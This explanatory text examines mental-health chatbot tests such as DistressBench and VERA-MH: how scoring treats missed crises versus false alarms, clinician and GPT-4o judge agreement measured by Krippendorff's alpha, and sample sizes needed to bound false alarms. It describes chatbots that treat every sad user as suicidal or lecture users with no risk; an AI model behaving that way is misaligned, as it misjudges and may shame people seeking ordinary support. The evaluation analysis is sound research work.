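DistressBench contains only crises, so a chatbot that treated every sad user as suicidal could do well on it. Researchers can fix this by adding harmless emotional messages, such as grief, exaggeration, fiction and accounts of suicidal thoughts from years ago. The most useful additions would be near-copies of the crisis messages. For example, "I can't see the point without her" could appear once before a goodbye and once before a question about whether to keep paying for her gym membership. Researchers should report missed crises and false alarms separately, because a combined score can hide a large number of either.

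VERA-MH, the open-source test that Bentley and colleagues evaluated, uses one language model to play users at four levels of suicide risk, including none, and another to judge how a chatbot responds. The judge rates whether the chatbot detects risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI.

But the scoring counts missing a sign of suicide risk as "high potential for harm", and seeing risk where there is none as only "suboptimal but low potential for harm". After a false alarm on a user with no risk, the other four ratings automatically become "not relevant", so a chatbot could lecture or shame such a user and lose no more points than one that gently asked an unnecessary question. There were also few chances to observe false alarms, since only about 14% of the clinicians' ratings of suicide risk were "none".

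Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 16.96%. Given how often they used each rating, they would have disagreed on about 72.2% by chance. These rates give an alpha of about 0.77. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. A majority view is more stable than any one person's opinion, so the higher score doesn't mean GPT-4o is a better judge than a clinician. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as another rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76.

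The most common disagreement between clinicians was that one rated a reply "best practice" and another rated it "high potential for harm". The four language models tested as judges caught between 77% and 85% of the failings that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, so outsiders might agree with them less. Because so few of the conversations involved no risk, the overall alpha is weak evidence of whether clinicians and the judge agree on false alarms.

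A fair test of false alarms would need to be much larger. If a chatbot makes no mistakes on a set of harmless messages, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by the number of messages. For 500 messages, that is 0.6%, or about 6,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million ChatGPT messages. For half of the flags in that example to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.045%. To show that a detector was at least that good, researchers would need to test it on about 6,700 harmless messages and find no mistakes.
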